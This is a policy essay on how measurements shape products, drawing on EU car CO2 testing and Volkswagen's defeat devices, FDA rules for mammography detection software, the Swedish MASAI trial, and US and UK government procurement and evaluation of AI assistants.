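European carmakers measure CO2 by running a car on rollers in a laboratory. This is nearly the same as measuring fuel use, because almost all the carbon in the fuel becomes CO2. In 2009 the European Union set mandatory limits on the average laboratory result for each maker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Makers met the 2015 limits two years early.

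Meanwhile, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, was collecting records of what cars burned on the road. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars. They define the gap as

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

and found that it grew from about 8% for cars of 2001 to 39% for cars of 2017. The table below uses their estimates from one source, a German website where drivers log the fuel they buy, which gives slightly smaller gaps.

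| New cars of | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, but the website's results agree with a German survey designed to be representative. Later ICCT work puts the gap at 4% in 2001 and about 37% in 2016, so its exact size is uncertain by a few points, but it clearly grew.

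Cars' emissions on the road fell faster after 2007, by 17 g/km in ten years compared with 2 g/km in the previous six. The limits probably contributed, although fuel prices and the 2008 recession may have helped. But official emissions fell by 40 g/km over the same ten years, so less than half of the official improvement occurred on the road.

Most of the gap between test and road results came from how makers tested. Before a car goes on the rollers, the laboratory needs figures for its air and tyre resistance, which the makers supplied. Independent testers measured higher resistance on the same models. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these figures account for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and loopholes in the laboratory account for more than half. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* attributes a smaller share,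 10 to 20%, to the margins of the certification procedure. Equipment also contributed, because testers left the air conditioning off and engines that stop at traffic lights save more fuel in the test than on the road.

The gap tended to jump when a maker released a new version of a model, which suggests that makers prepared each new version for the test. If drivers had become more aggressive, the gap would have grown for old and new designs alike.

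A carmaker that reported realistic figures had to spend more on engineering to meet the same limit than one that didn't. Buyers paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied.

### Defeat devices

Most of this was legal, but defeat devices were not. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing defeat software in diesel cars, and Volkswagen admitted it. The software detected an official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds. During a test, it ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of pollutants, at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more than the law allowed.

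Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Repeating the laboratory test more precisely would not have exposed it, because the software would have detected that test too.

The European Union has since added road tests that measure nitrogen oxides with similar portable equipment. Software that detects laboratory testing can't help a carmaker pass these tests, but the carmaker can still tune a car to the range of driving conditions the rules allow.

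### A better test, and meters in the cars

In 2017, Europe began replacing its laboratory test for CO2 emissions with a new laboratory test designed to resemble real driving more closely. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records the fuel they use. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now check the official CO2 values by testing cars already in use.

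These changes narrowed the gap for cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that do not plug in. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars and found that the gap for this group was 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. That is about half the peak under the old test, but it is growing again. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports an earlier Commission analysis, which found a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels registered in 2021.

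The new test failed badly for plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or an engine. Their emissions on the road were 265% above the official figure in 2021 and 401% above it, or about five times as high, in 2023. The main cause is an assumption about how much people drive on the battery. Suppose a car emits 160 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes 85% electric driving, the official figure is 24 g/km. If owners seldom plug the car in and manage only 25%, it emits 120 g/km, five times the official figure, even if the laboratory measured the car perfectly.

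Official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by only 1%.

The meters make it possible to correct the official values, but someone has to decide to do so. The EU corrected the formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. According to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

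A new test can also create new ways to game it. The EU set its later limits as percentage cuts from a starting value measured under the new procedure, so a carmaker could loosen those limits by scoring badly at the start. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculates in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that inflating the starting values by 10 g/km would wipe out more than half the fuel savings expected by 2025.

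Checking cars already on the road may work better than redesigning the laboratory test. In a press release reprinted in Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge of the ICCT points out that US authorities have long tested such cars independently, and that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less there. The comparison is suggestive, but the two markets also differ in their cars, test cycles and rules.

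### Four conditions for a measure to change designs

Each of the conditions below visibly affected what carmakers did. Both cases come from one industry, however, so the conditions are a checklist and may not hold elsewhere.

1. The measure tracks the real goal and is costly to game. What matters is whether gaming costs more than improving the product. Suppose engineering costs a maker €50 per car for each gram of CO2 it removes, and clever test preparation costs €5. The maker will use up the clever preparation first, and a stricter limit will bring real engineering only after that. In a crash test there is no equally cheap substitute for a stronger structure, though a maker can still save money on the side that nobody tests. An assistive metric has the plug-in hybrid's problem too, because how much a system helps depends on how people use it. A staggered rollout among the buyer's own staff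 could do the job that the meters do for cars.

2. The result reaches whoever chooses the product, in a form that helps them choose. Magazines and advertisements carried crash ratings to car buyers. European buyers also saw an official fuel figure, but it was wrong, and by 2004 American buyers saw nearly the same stars on every car. An average uplift of 20 points would be just as useless to an agency if every bidder had it.

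3. That chooser matters to the maker's income. No law required good small-overlap ratings, and only one organisation ran the test, yet 13 manufacturers rebuilt vehicles for it because American car buyers are worth a great deal to them. The European limits worked through fines, which also reach a maker's income. A maker can afford to ignore a rating if the people who care about it buy very little.

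4. The measure stays valid long enough for makers to redesign. Carmakers redesign a model only every few years, and about a decade passed before nearly all vehicles did well in the small-overlap test. A test that changed every year would have given them nothing to design for, but a test that stays the same for too long ends up like NCAP in 2004. AI developers release new models within months, so a measure of assistance need not last a decade. It does need to stay comparable from one model to the next, which is hard for uplift scores because they go out of date so quickly.

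## A regulator that required an assistive metric: computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of cancer and marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product in 1998. FDA's current rule, reprinted in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER*, requires makers to show that the software "improves reader performance" (the readers are radiologists) before they can sell it. This is the closest precedent for making an assistive metric a condition of market entry. But the first products on the market passed a weaker test, and a large study of American clinics found no benefit from the software.

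### Reading the same cases with and without the software

A radiologist reading screening mammograms decides which women to recall for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled. Software can raise sensitivity just by making radiologists recall more women, so a fair test also needs a measure that improves only when their judgement does.

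The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Each reader rates how likely each case is to be cancer. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The assistive metric is then

uplift = average over readers of (AUC with the software − AUC without it)

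In a multi-reader, multi-case study, the same radiologists read the same cases with and without the computer aid, so a strong reader or an easy case can't favour either side. Using many readers and cases lets the analyst estimate how much the result would change with other radiologists and patients. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, FDA requires this design. The readers should be typical of those who would do the work in practice, and they should not know which patients have the disease or how common it is among the cases.

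For example, in the study behind M-Vu, a product FDA approved in 2012, twenty-one radiologists read 280 old film mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They read the cases in random order and under lighting like a clinic's. For each case, they recorded a judgement without the software, looked at its marks, and then recorded a second judgement. Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* reproduces FDA's summary of the study. A smaller study for a rival product, described in Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*, used much the same procedure.

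| Product | Readers and cases | AUC without → with | Sensitivity without → with | Specificity without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Vu (2012) | 21 and 280 | 0.885 → 0.902 | 86.5% → 90.1% | 64.9% → 62.3% |
| AccuDetect (2013) | 12 and 240 | 0.914 → 0.930 | 91.9% → 93.4% | 65.5% → 70.3% |

Both gains in AUC were statistically significant but small. Given 1,000 pairs, each with one cancer case and one healthy case, a radiologist using M-Vu would correctly rate the cancer case as more suspicious in about 16 more pairs than without it. M-Vu alone had a sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 28.6%, both lower than the radiologists', so its uplift was also synergy.

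This procedure gives every case a second look, which may account for some of the improvement. The study in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017), for a product that highlights areas in three-dimensional breast images, avoided this problem by having its 20 readers see each case once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The maker had to show that radiologists read faster and that their AUC did not fall by 0.05 or more, but not that accuracy improved. That margin is about three times M-Vu's gain, so a product could in principle reduce accuracy by more than M-Vu increased it and still pass.

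### Weaker evidence for the first products

The first approved product was R2 Technology's ImageChecker. FDA (1998) announced that the software helped radiologists detect almost 88 cancers in 100, up from about 80. FDA estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, while the other half looked benign. The software was meant to catch oversights, so the claim implied that it would recover nearly eight of the ten overlooked cancers. FDA based its approval on the maker's studies, in which radiologists reviewed more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the advice of an expert panel that endorsed the product unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

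R2 later changed its claims. In one version, it promised early detection of 30,500 additional cancers for every 100,000 that screening already found. In February 2002, the FDA approved a narrower claim that the software could allow earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before, according to beudamed's *P970058 S012*.

The evidence for such a claim is easier to examine for MammoReader, which FDA approved in January 2002. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces the summary. The maker collected 327 cancer cases in which an earlier mammogram had been read as negative. Three radiologists compared the earlier and later images side by side and judged whether the cancer was already visible in the earlier one, and suspicious enough to justify a recall if something had drawn their attention to it. After weighting the cases by how many of the three agreed,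 the maker counted 109 such cancers. The software had marked 75 of them, or 23% of the 327.

Nobody in that study read the same case both with and without the software. The radiologists already knew that each woman had cancer and where it was, which makes a faint shadow look much more suspicious. FDA acknowledged that the percentage might be too high for this reason.

The maker did compare assisted and unassisted reading in a separate study, but only to see how often radiologists recalled women. Ten radiologists read 300 ordinary screening mammograms, each reading half with the software and half without. Their recall rate rose from 15.1% to 18.1% with the software. Almost none of the 300 cases were cancers, so the study could not show whether the software helped radiologists find more of them.

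FDA did not send MammoReader to its expert panel, because the application largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed. That suggests the ImageChecker's evidence was of a similar kind. These products therefore reached the market without a demonstration that they improved reading, which M-Vu's maker later had to supply.

### Payment and the rise in use

Approval alone did not make the software popular. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress had already required Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare raised its payment for it. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

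The timing suggests that payment was a major cause, though probably not the only one. Clinics were also moving from film to digital images. The ImageChecker had to scan each film with a laser before analysing it, and digital images removed that step.

By 2015, Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. The payment did not depend on whether the radiologist found more cancers.

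### No benefit in 625,625 examinations

Constance Lehman and colleagues published the largest test of the software in American practice in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. They used registries that link mammograms to cancer records to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening, or before their next screening if that came sooner. The study covered 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists, at 66 facilities, read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it.

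| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9%) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 91.6% (91.0–92.2%) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, so the table does not show that the software did harm. But any benefit was probably small. After adjusting for differences between the women, even the most favourable value in the 95% interval would raise sensitivity only from 87.3% to about 88.3%. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software, when they might still have been learning to use it, did not change the result.

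Radiologists using the software found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations, compared with 0.9 without it), an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer that does not always become dangerous. They did not find invasive cancers more often.

The 107 radiologists who only sometimes used the software had lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%), a statistically significant difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists might have used the software more often for difficult mammograms. "CAD is a story of getting ahead of ourselves", Lehman told the trade site AuntMinnie (*Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*). The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) reports that a commentary on the study called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD.

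All these examinations took place before FDA approved M-Vu, so Lehman and colleagues mostly measured products that had entered the market on weaker evidence. They did not test whether M-Vu's gain in reader studies carried over to clinical practice.

### Why the benefit did not appear

Early reader studies, mostly done outside FDA review, give some idea of how laboratory results compared with clinical ones. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With the software, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and the recall rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. A test made up of missed cancers gives the software unusually many chances to help. A later and larger reader study, cited by Lehman and colleagues, found that the software had no effect, so the choice of cases and readers seems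 to matter a great deal.

Reader studies also include a far higher proportion of women with cancer than ordinary screening does. In the M-Vu study, the average radiologist using the software found about five more cancers among the 140 women who had the disease, and wrongly recalled about four more of the 140 who did not. In ordinary screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer. With the same changes in sensitivity and specificity, radiologists would find 0.18 more cancers per 1,000 women screened and wrongly recall 26 more women, or about 140 false alarms for each extra cancer.

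Radiologists may also behave differently in a study. Readers in M-Vu's study recalled about 35% of the healthy cases even without the software, whereas the radiologists in Lehman's data recalled less than 9% of healthy women. Study readers probably expect more cancers, and no patient suffers if they are wrong. Software that helps radiologists under those conditions may not help them in routine screening.

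Another likely reason is that radiologists have to dismiss so many false marks that they may well dismiss the useful ones too. MammoReader placed 1,099 marks on its 300 ordinary examinations, and the maker assumed that virtually all were false. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic view, it would help find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

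Radiologists can also rely on the software too much. Another reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite found that radiologists were less likely to report some visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them. To guard against this, radiologists are instructed to read the whole mammogram before they turn on the marks. Readers in AccuDetect's study had to follow that order, because they could not change their first judgement once they had stored it. Clinics under time pressure may be less strict, in which case the benefit in the study would depend on a habit that ordinary users don't have.

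Finally, once the FDA had approved a product, insurers paid the same for a reading whether or not the software helped, so nobody had a strong financial reason to fix these problems. Of the four conditions drawn from the car industry, a link between the measured result and the maker's income was the one most clearly missing.

### The Swedish trial

Current AI for mammography has much better evidence behind it. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

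*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. The rest went to one, so the AI replaced one of the two readings for most women. It also supported the radiologists' decisions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is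 more reassuring than the rise in non-invasive disease that Lehman and colleagues found with the older software.

The trial's latest analysis counts interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that radiologists missed. The AI arm had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

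MASAI is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but it does not isolate uplift. In terms of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's production function, it changed both K, by adding an AI system, and L, by cutting human reading by 44%. The totals don't show how much one radiologist gained from the AI's support, because the comparison was with two radiologists. A screening programme short of staff doesn't need to know this, but an American clinic might, because American mammograms usually get only one reading, so there is no second reading to save.

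Hiding the AI's result from radiologists while they read a mammogram removes the danger that they will rely on its marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. If the AI's score was high enough, radiologists discussed the case even when neither reader had flagged it. Reading by two radiologists and the AI did better than the conventional procedure. Because the AI provided a separate reading and didn't improve the radiologists' own, a measure of individual uplift would miss its value.

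MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, and a newer version has since come out. In Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. It did no better on interval cancers. Switching to the newer version therefore seems unlikely to make results worse.

### FDA keeps its requirement

In 2020, the FDA moved detection software from its strictest approval process to a lighter one, 510(k), in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The change also required such software to improve readers' performance. The July 2025 clearance of MammoScreen 4 relied on three multi-reader, multi-case studies, according to Innolitics.

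In October 2025, the software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for an exemption for radiology AI products. A maker with clearance for one such product could have launched others without a new application if it met requirements for studies after release (AuntMinnie, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products and that prospective clinical trials of such software were still scarce.

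FDA denied the exemption request on April 1, 2026, so the requirement to test before sale remained. It was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already in use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also doubted that one clearance proves a maker competent to build the next product, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. FDA suggested that makers use change control plans, which set out future updates for FDA to review in advance.

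### Measuring before and after deployment

The history of CAD supports FDA's refusal. By the time Lehman and colleagues published, 17 years had passed since the first approval and 13 since Medicare had raised its payment. Clinics had bought the software and built it into their routines. Only a test before sale can keep a useless product from spreading in the first place, and it needs relatively few cases. M-Vu's test used 280, while MASAI's interim analysis alone included 80,033 women.

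However, a reader study can show only that radiologists are able to do better with the software under study conditions. That is a reasonable basis for allowing the software to be sold, but it was a poor reason to pay clinics every time they used it, because a payer needs to know whether patients benefit. Medicare could have made its higher payment temporary and continued it only if outcomes improved. Much of the necessary data existed, since the registries that Lehman and colleagues used were already linking mammograms to cancer diagnoses.

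Measurement after release also has to begin before everyone adopts the product. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the registries were digital and read with CAD, up from 5% in 2003. Lehman and colleagues had a comparison group because 82 of their radiologists never used the software and 107 used it only sometimes. After a few more years of paid adoption, there might have been too few unassisted readings to show that the software made no difference.

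## Government procurement

A government buyer can reward assistance without a new law. It already writes down what it wants, scores the bids and pays the winner, so it can score uplift too. In the United States, three recent memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, affect how agencies buy AI. The memos leave room for an assistive metric at almost every stage of a purchase, but none of them calls for one.

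### From requirement to renewal

The main memo is M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts that agencies opened to bids from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed after that date. It does not cover national security systems.

An agency buying AI could require software that reads benefit claims, or it could require that its caseworkers decide claims more accurately than they do now. The second requirement would suit OMB's memo, in which OMB strongly encourages agencies to state the outcome they want and let vendors propose how to reach it. To write that requirement, the agency has to find out how accurately its caseworkers decide claims today. OMB does tell agencies to consider whether their metrics can measure the baseline performance of the AI system, but not that of the staff who use it.

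Officials then research the market. Where practicable, they should seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to actual use. A few dozen staff could try each system at this point. A trial that small would detect only large effects, so it would mainly help rule out products that plainly don't help staff.

The call for bids comes next, and this is where an agency most easily loses its chance to judge bids on uplift. American agencies must state their evaluation factors and the factors' relative importance in the call, so an agency that leaves uplift out can't add it after the bids arrive. M-25-22 suggests some factors, such as well-documented interfaces and transparent pricing, but these are meant to stop an agency from becoming dependent on one vendor, and none concerns the people who will use the system.

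When evaluating bids, an agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". This requirement is the best opportunity in the memo to introduce an assistive metric. The memo doesn't specify whether people should take part in the tests, so an agency could meet the requirement with a human uplift study or an automated benchmark. The benchmark is cheaper, and an official with little time will probably choose it.

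The contract can solve two problems that trouble university researchers. OMB requires agencies to use their own test data in independent evaluations and to keep that data from the vendor, so the vendor cannot train on it. Vendors must also allow the access and time that an evaluation needs. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. An agency could define those standards as a minimum uplift and could withhold part of the price until staff reach it.

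After the award, the agency should periodically evaluate the system's value to the government and, where practical, collect feedback from users. With the staggered rollout described earlier, this evaluation would measure uplift in time for the renewal decision. OMB already wants agencies to set criteria for when to stop using a system, and a sensible criterion would be that staff do no better with the system than without it.

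### One evaluation factor, two bids

Suppose an agency wants software to help caseworkers check benefit claims, and the law requires a person to make each decision. The agency receives two bids, for Systems A and B from the first section. People score 60 alone, 82 with A and 78 with B. On their own, A scores 70 and B scores 85. A costs $10.5 million and B costs $10 million.

The agency might draft its factor like this:

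> Assisted performance is worth up to 40 points. The agency will randomly assign 1,200 of its caseworkers to one of the two systems or to the tools they use now. Each caseworker will decide claims drawn at random from last year's closed files, which bidders will not see. Reviewers who do not know which tool a caseworker used will score each decision out of 100. A bid's uplift is the average score of caseworkers using its system minus the average score of those using current tools. A bid earns 4/3 points for each point of uplift, up to 40.

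Price is worth another 40 points. The cheapest bid gets all of them, and A gets 40 × 10 ÷ 10.5 = 38.1. Security is worth 20, and both bids earn 16. Many federal agencies rate bids with words such as "acceptable" instead of adding up points, but points make the arithmetic easier to follow. The table shows how the result changes as the agency divides the remaining 40 points between an autonomy benchmark and assisted performance.

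| Benchmark weight | Assisted-performance weight | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 82.1 | 90.0 | B |
| 20 | 20 | 82.8 | 85.0 | B |
| 0 | 40 | 83.4 | 80.0 | A |

A wins only if assisted performance is worth more than about 28 of the 40 points. An even split favours B, as in the first section.

The rule for converting uplift into points also matters. If the agency gave the best bid full marks and scaled the other bid against it, as it does with price, A would score about 24 points on assisted performance and win.

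Measurement error could also change the winner. With all 40 points on assisted performance, A's measured uplift must exceed B's by about 1.4 points to make up for A's higher price, and the true gap is 4 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the agency would choose the wrong bidder about 3% of the time with 400 caseworkers per group and about 23% of the time with 64. At the earlier figure of $1,000 per participant, the larger study would cost $1.2 million, or about 12% of what the agency is spending on the software.

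### What vendors already have to disclose

Federal buyers of language models already receive scores, though usually for models working alone. M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements an executive order against "woke AI", under which models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. To check this, agencies must request four things from bidders for language model contracts: an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card.

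A card is a developer's summary of how it made and tested a product. According to OMB, it often includes scores on language-model benchmarks. A footnote allows agencies to use these disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, if the call for bids includes a relevant evaluation factor. Federal agencies could therefore easily use autonomy benchmarks in purchasing decisions, because the scores come with the bids and someone else has paid for them.

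An agency could use the same footnote to promote assistive metrics by asking vendors to include any human uplift study in their cards and then scoring it. For the reasons given earlier, it should not rank bids by the results of studies that vendors ran themselves with different participants and tasks. But it could award a few points for having run a registered study, which would at least give vendors a reason to start running them. Agencies may have little time to do this, since the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

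The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, has added a contract clause on language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause applies when the model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into it or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run "automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Those other factors could include usefulness to staff, but automated assessments don't involve staff using the model.

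The clause's oversight requirements come closer to addressing assistance. Vendors must give the government commercially reasonable means to oversee the model, intervene in its work and trace what it did, and the system must show users a summary of the steps it records (MeriTalk, *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). A caseworker needs such features to catch a system's mistakes, but a vendor can comply by supplying them, whether or not they help anyone catch more mistakes.

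### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

Since August 2025, GSA has also run USAi, a platform on which federal employees can try different models for chat, coding and summarising before their agency buys one. At launch, GSA described it as an "evaluation suite" and promised dashboards and usage analytics. Agencies can test how a model performs in certain uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't, and rerun the tests as often as they like.

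Agencies can't see whether AI models make their staff more productive. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told a conference audience in May 2026 that "the big issue that we're facing is how do we calculate ROI", meaning return on investment (FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*). Whitman thought that "we know something is there". The programmers in METR's first trial also thought AI was helping them, but it slowed them down.

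An agreement of March 18, 2026 could have filled this gap. CAISI, which tests advanced models for the US government, agreed to help GSA develop ways to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality within real-world user workflows" on USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also promises guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. GSA's announcement adds that CAISI will help it select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in federal workflows.

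The most promising phrase in these documents, "real-world user workflows", could mean that employees do their work with and without a model and someone measures the difference. It could equally mean that a computer gives the model realistic federal documents and scores its answers. Neither announcement mentions a comparison group.

No guideline, checklist or test result from the agreement appears to have become public by late October 2026. When the agreement was announced, GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation practices, its rubric or whether it would publish the assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The two agencies may be doing good work in private, but unpublished scores can influence developers only through the agencies that see them.

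Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs for USAi, which used to be free (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). In return, GSA aims to handle acquisition and testing for them (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). Central testing would suit uplift studies well, since twenty agencies whose staff do similar work could share a $1.2 million study for $60,000 each.

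### What the British government learned from Copilot

The British government has tried to measure assistance in its own offices. From October to December 2024, 20,000 employees of twelve public bodies received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a minister said that the experiment had used a "robust methodology".

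The 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a range, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range. The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so users whom Copilot slowed down could not report it. The report describes no comparison group without Copilot.

The survey also seems to have drawn more responses from keen users. About 20% of licence holders did not use Copilot in a typical 30-day period, but only 2% of respondents said they had not used it at all. The Government Digital Service says plainly that users reported the savings themselves and that readers should consider other research on how reliable such figures are.

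The Department for Business and Trade took part in this trial but also ran its own evaluation (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. It then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week, in which users recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. The department could analyse 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers, covering 1,424 tasks.

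The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) corrects these estimates in two ways. It counts the time spent as a loss if users threw away what Copilot produced, or if they did a task only because they had Copilot. With these corrections, the average saving fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting a document, but from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

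The department concluded that it had no robust evidence of improved productivity, although its figures are close to the 26 minutes a day in the other study. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times users recorded that task gives about 610 hours for 300 people in one week, or roughly 25 minutes per person per working day. Without the corrections, it would be around 55 minutes. In both studies, users who replied believed that Copilot saved them nearly half an hour a day. The reports differ mainly in how much they conclude from that belief.

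The department had some reason for caution, because it also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short tasks. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
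| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

In the diaries, users reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but here Copilot users took longer and made more mistakes. On slides, measuring time alone would have shown a large gain and missed a sharp drop in accuracy.

Eleven people are far too few to establish these results. Even if everyone had done every task, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. The department treats the results as supplementary and notes that it collected little data on productivity because this was not a key aim of the evaluation. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the productivity of those who used it, but only six gave their views.

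The department came close to running a proper trial. It had given around 300 licences to a random sample of its staff. If it had set the same tasks for them and for 300 randomly chosen colleagues without licences, it could have detected an effect as small as about 0.23 standard deviations. Most of the expense would have been staff time. The trial would still have measured the benefit of only one product, and an agency choosing between bids needs to test at least two.

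### Energy Star, accessibility and health records

Governments have made other technical measures count by tying purchases and subsidies to them. Three American cases differ in how well the measure matched the goal.

Energy Star began in 1992 as a voluntary label for computers that switched to a low-power state when idle. In April 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12845 required federal agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star requirements, with exceptions for cost, availability and performance. By the end of the decade, most new computers and nearly all new monitors qualified. The order probably helped, because the federal government was a very large buyer of computers and makers had little reason to produce a separate line for it. But the label came first, and laptop makers had already developed the technology, so it is unclear how much of the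 change the order caused.

The standard was also easy to meet. A maker could add a sleep mode cheaply, and a technician could check it with a power meter in minutes. But when Webber and colleagues (2001), of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, walked through eleven offices after hours, they found that only 44% of computers and 32% of monitors were off. They estimated that power management worked on 56% of monitors. The order had required vendors to ship equipment with the sleep feature on, but nobody checked that it stayed on.

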